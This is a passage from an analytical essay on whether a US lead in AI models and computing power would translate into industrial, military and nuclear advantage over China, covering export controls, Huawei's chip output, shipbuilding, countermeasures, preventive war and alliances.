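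Current estimates put China a year or less behind in AI models. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at six to nine months in November 2026. A report from the Center for a New American Security, which Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) presents in Chinese, estimates 3 to 12 months. The report adds that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that power use and slow responses have prevented wide deployment.

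Open-weight models, which anyone can download, let every other country follow the leader. They trail the leading models by four months in general ability and, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by six to seven months in cyber operations. A leader that relies on better hacking tools may therefore have about half a year before much of the world can match its current tools.

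Some of this catching up depends on the leader's own models and chips. Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists two other American sources, Nvidia chips smuggled into China and Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad. He reports that the US government and AI companies moved against all three practices in November, and describes the American lead as stretching from 3–6 months to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, also puts the upper end of the lead at nine months. It is too early to tell whether the restrictions will extend the lead that far.

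Espionage could let a rival catch up in models almost immediately. Aschenbrenner argued that China could steal the main algorithms, or the finished model, unless American laboratories greatly improved their security. A stolen model would still need chips to run on, so China would have the same AI but could run far fewer copies of it.

The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If AI improves twice as fast as before, a model seven months behind is missing twice as much progress.

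### Computing power and export controls

The American lead over China in computing power is much larger than the lead in models and probably harder to copy. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one and considers this advantage more important than a few months of research.

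Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, is even further behind. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million, and that its flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei would therefore add roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, largely because export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China.

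Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and will probably stay far behind until at least 2028. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then combined this with chip sales.

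China makes up part of the difference by renting computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China will have remote access to foreign computing power equivalent to a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. A ban on renting, if the United States and its partners could enforce it, would therefore hurt China much more than the loss of any one data centre.

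Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines can delay a rival by years, while secrecy about models has delayed rivals by only months. But the controls also encourage the rival to build its own industry, and China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths. An advantage in total computing power may also matter less if the leader splits it up. Parrack considers a case where China pools its chips while the United States can't. If five American companies shared a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project.

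### Why the leader in AI may not lead in production

China's advantages are in electricity, factories and shipyards, but for now it lacks AI chips. Aschenbrenner notes that in about a decade China added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* that this build-out could help it narrow the AI gap.

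| Late 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI models | In the lead | About 6–9 months behind |
| AI computing power | 7–9 times China's | Partly rented abroad |
| Main chip designer's output | About 6 million chips | About 1.5 million weaker chips |
| Share of world manufacturing (recent years) | About 17 percent | Nearly 30 percent |
| Share of merchant shipbuilding (recent years) | About 0.1 percent | More than half |

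China's manufacturing output is worth about 1.7 times that of the United States. If both countries automated their industry and doubled its output every 14 months, the United States would need a head start of about 11 months to match China's output. With a seven-month head start, it would reach roughly 83 percent of Chinese output.

The difference in shipbuilding is far larger. A US Navy intelligence slide that became public in 2023 put Chinese shipyard capacity at about 23 million tons a year and American capacity at less than 100,000. At the same pace, American yards would need a head start of about nine years. Those figures mostly reflect merchant ships, so China's advantage in warships is smaller. The United States could also expand its yards faster than the rest of its industry. Even so, a seven-month AI lead would not make up for the difference in shipyards.

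More computing power could still let the United States automate sooner, since every robot needs some. How much this helps depends on how much computing power it takes to replace each worker, which is Binder's most uncertain estimate. On the central estimate, a server with eight chips replaces 130 workers, so Horinger alone could replace about 1.3 million. China would then have enough computing power to automate many factories, and its larger stock of machines would be a great advantage. If replacing each worker takes 100 times as much computing power, Horinger could replace only about 13,000, and the American advantage in chips would matter much more.

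### Cheap countermeasures

A rival doesn't have to match the leader's production if it can stop most of the weapons. If the leader makes four times as many drones as the rival, but the rival shoots down three-quarters of them, the number that get through equals the rival's own output. Ukraine has at times stopped far more than three-quarters of Russia's long-range drones, and its interceptor drones cost much less than their targets.

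The leader's AI can help it get around such defences, but the rival's AI can help improve them, and models seven months old may be good enough for that. Countermeasures also work better for defending territory than for taking it. They could help China resist an attack on its coast, or help Taiwan resist China, without giving either a way to defeat the other.

### Attack before the build-up is ready

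A rival that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight early. Suppose it thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning now and a 20 percent chance in five years, and that its losses in a war would equal a quarter of the value of what is at stake. Fighting now is worth 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 of that value. Waiting is worth at most about 0.20, even if the rival avoids war by accepting a settlement that reflects its weaker position, so it attacks. If its losses would equal 40 percent of the value at stake, fighting now is worth only 0.10, so it waits.

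In 1941, Japan had to decide whether to attack the United States before falling further behind. The United States had begun a huge naval expansion in 1940 and cut off Japan's oil the next year, so Japan's position would get worse every month. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor but could not reach the American shipyards, which soon outbuilt its own. The case suggests that export controls can lead a rival to attack sooner, and that the attack may fail if the factories survive.

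Sabotage is a less risky option. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm damaged roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them within months. A delay of that length would not stop an industrial build-up, but it could erase a seven-month lead. A rival might cause such a delay by damaging a few transformers or a supplier that is hard to replace. The leading state can make this harder by spreading out its factories and keeping spare parts.

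### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that they may protect a weaker state even after it has lost the industrial race. Aschenbrenner doubts this protection would last, because better sensors might find missile submarines, tiny drones might sabotage launchers, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

A surprise attack on a rival's nuclear weapons, and the missile defences meant to stop any that survive, would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose the rival has 500 warheads, the attack destroys 95 percent of them, and the defences stop 90 percent of the rest. Two or three still get through. Even if the attack destroys 99 percent and the defences stop 98 percent of the rest, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one warhead gets through. The leading state could not rehearse the attack under real conditions, and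 its rival could respond by building more missiles or preparing to launch them on warning.

Defences on that scale would also need industrial growth that an AI lead has not yet produced. By August 2026 the United States had fewer than 300 THAAD interceptors left. A much more capable AI might find a way to overcome the deterrent with fewer weapons, but an attempt to remove it would give the rival its strongest reason to strike first.

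Deterrence also covers only some conflicts. Russia's nuclear weapons have not stopped Ukraine from bombing its refineries. A state that falls far behind could keep its independence and still lose a limited war at sea or its influence over its neighbours.

### Alliances

Allies can supply much of what a leader in AI lacks. South Korea and Japan build most of the merchant ships not built in China, and Davidson notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

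China could form a bloc of its own, and cheap open-weight models may help it attract partners. An American-led bloc would also have to hold together. Davidson points out that if 51 percent of the world can outgrow the other 49, some members of the bloc might later try to outgrow their partners in the same way. Shared values or binding commitments could ease that fear. The bloc's exposure to attack would be harder to reduce, because many of the allied factories the United States depends on are in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, well within range of Chinese missiles.
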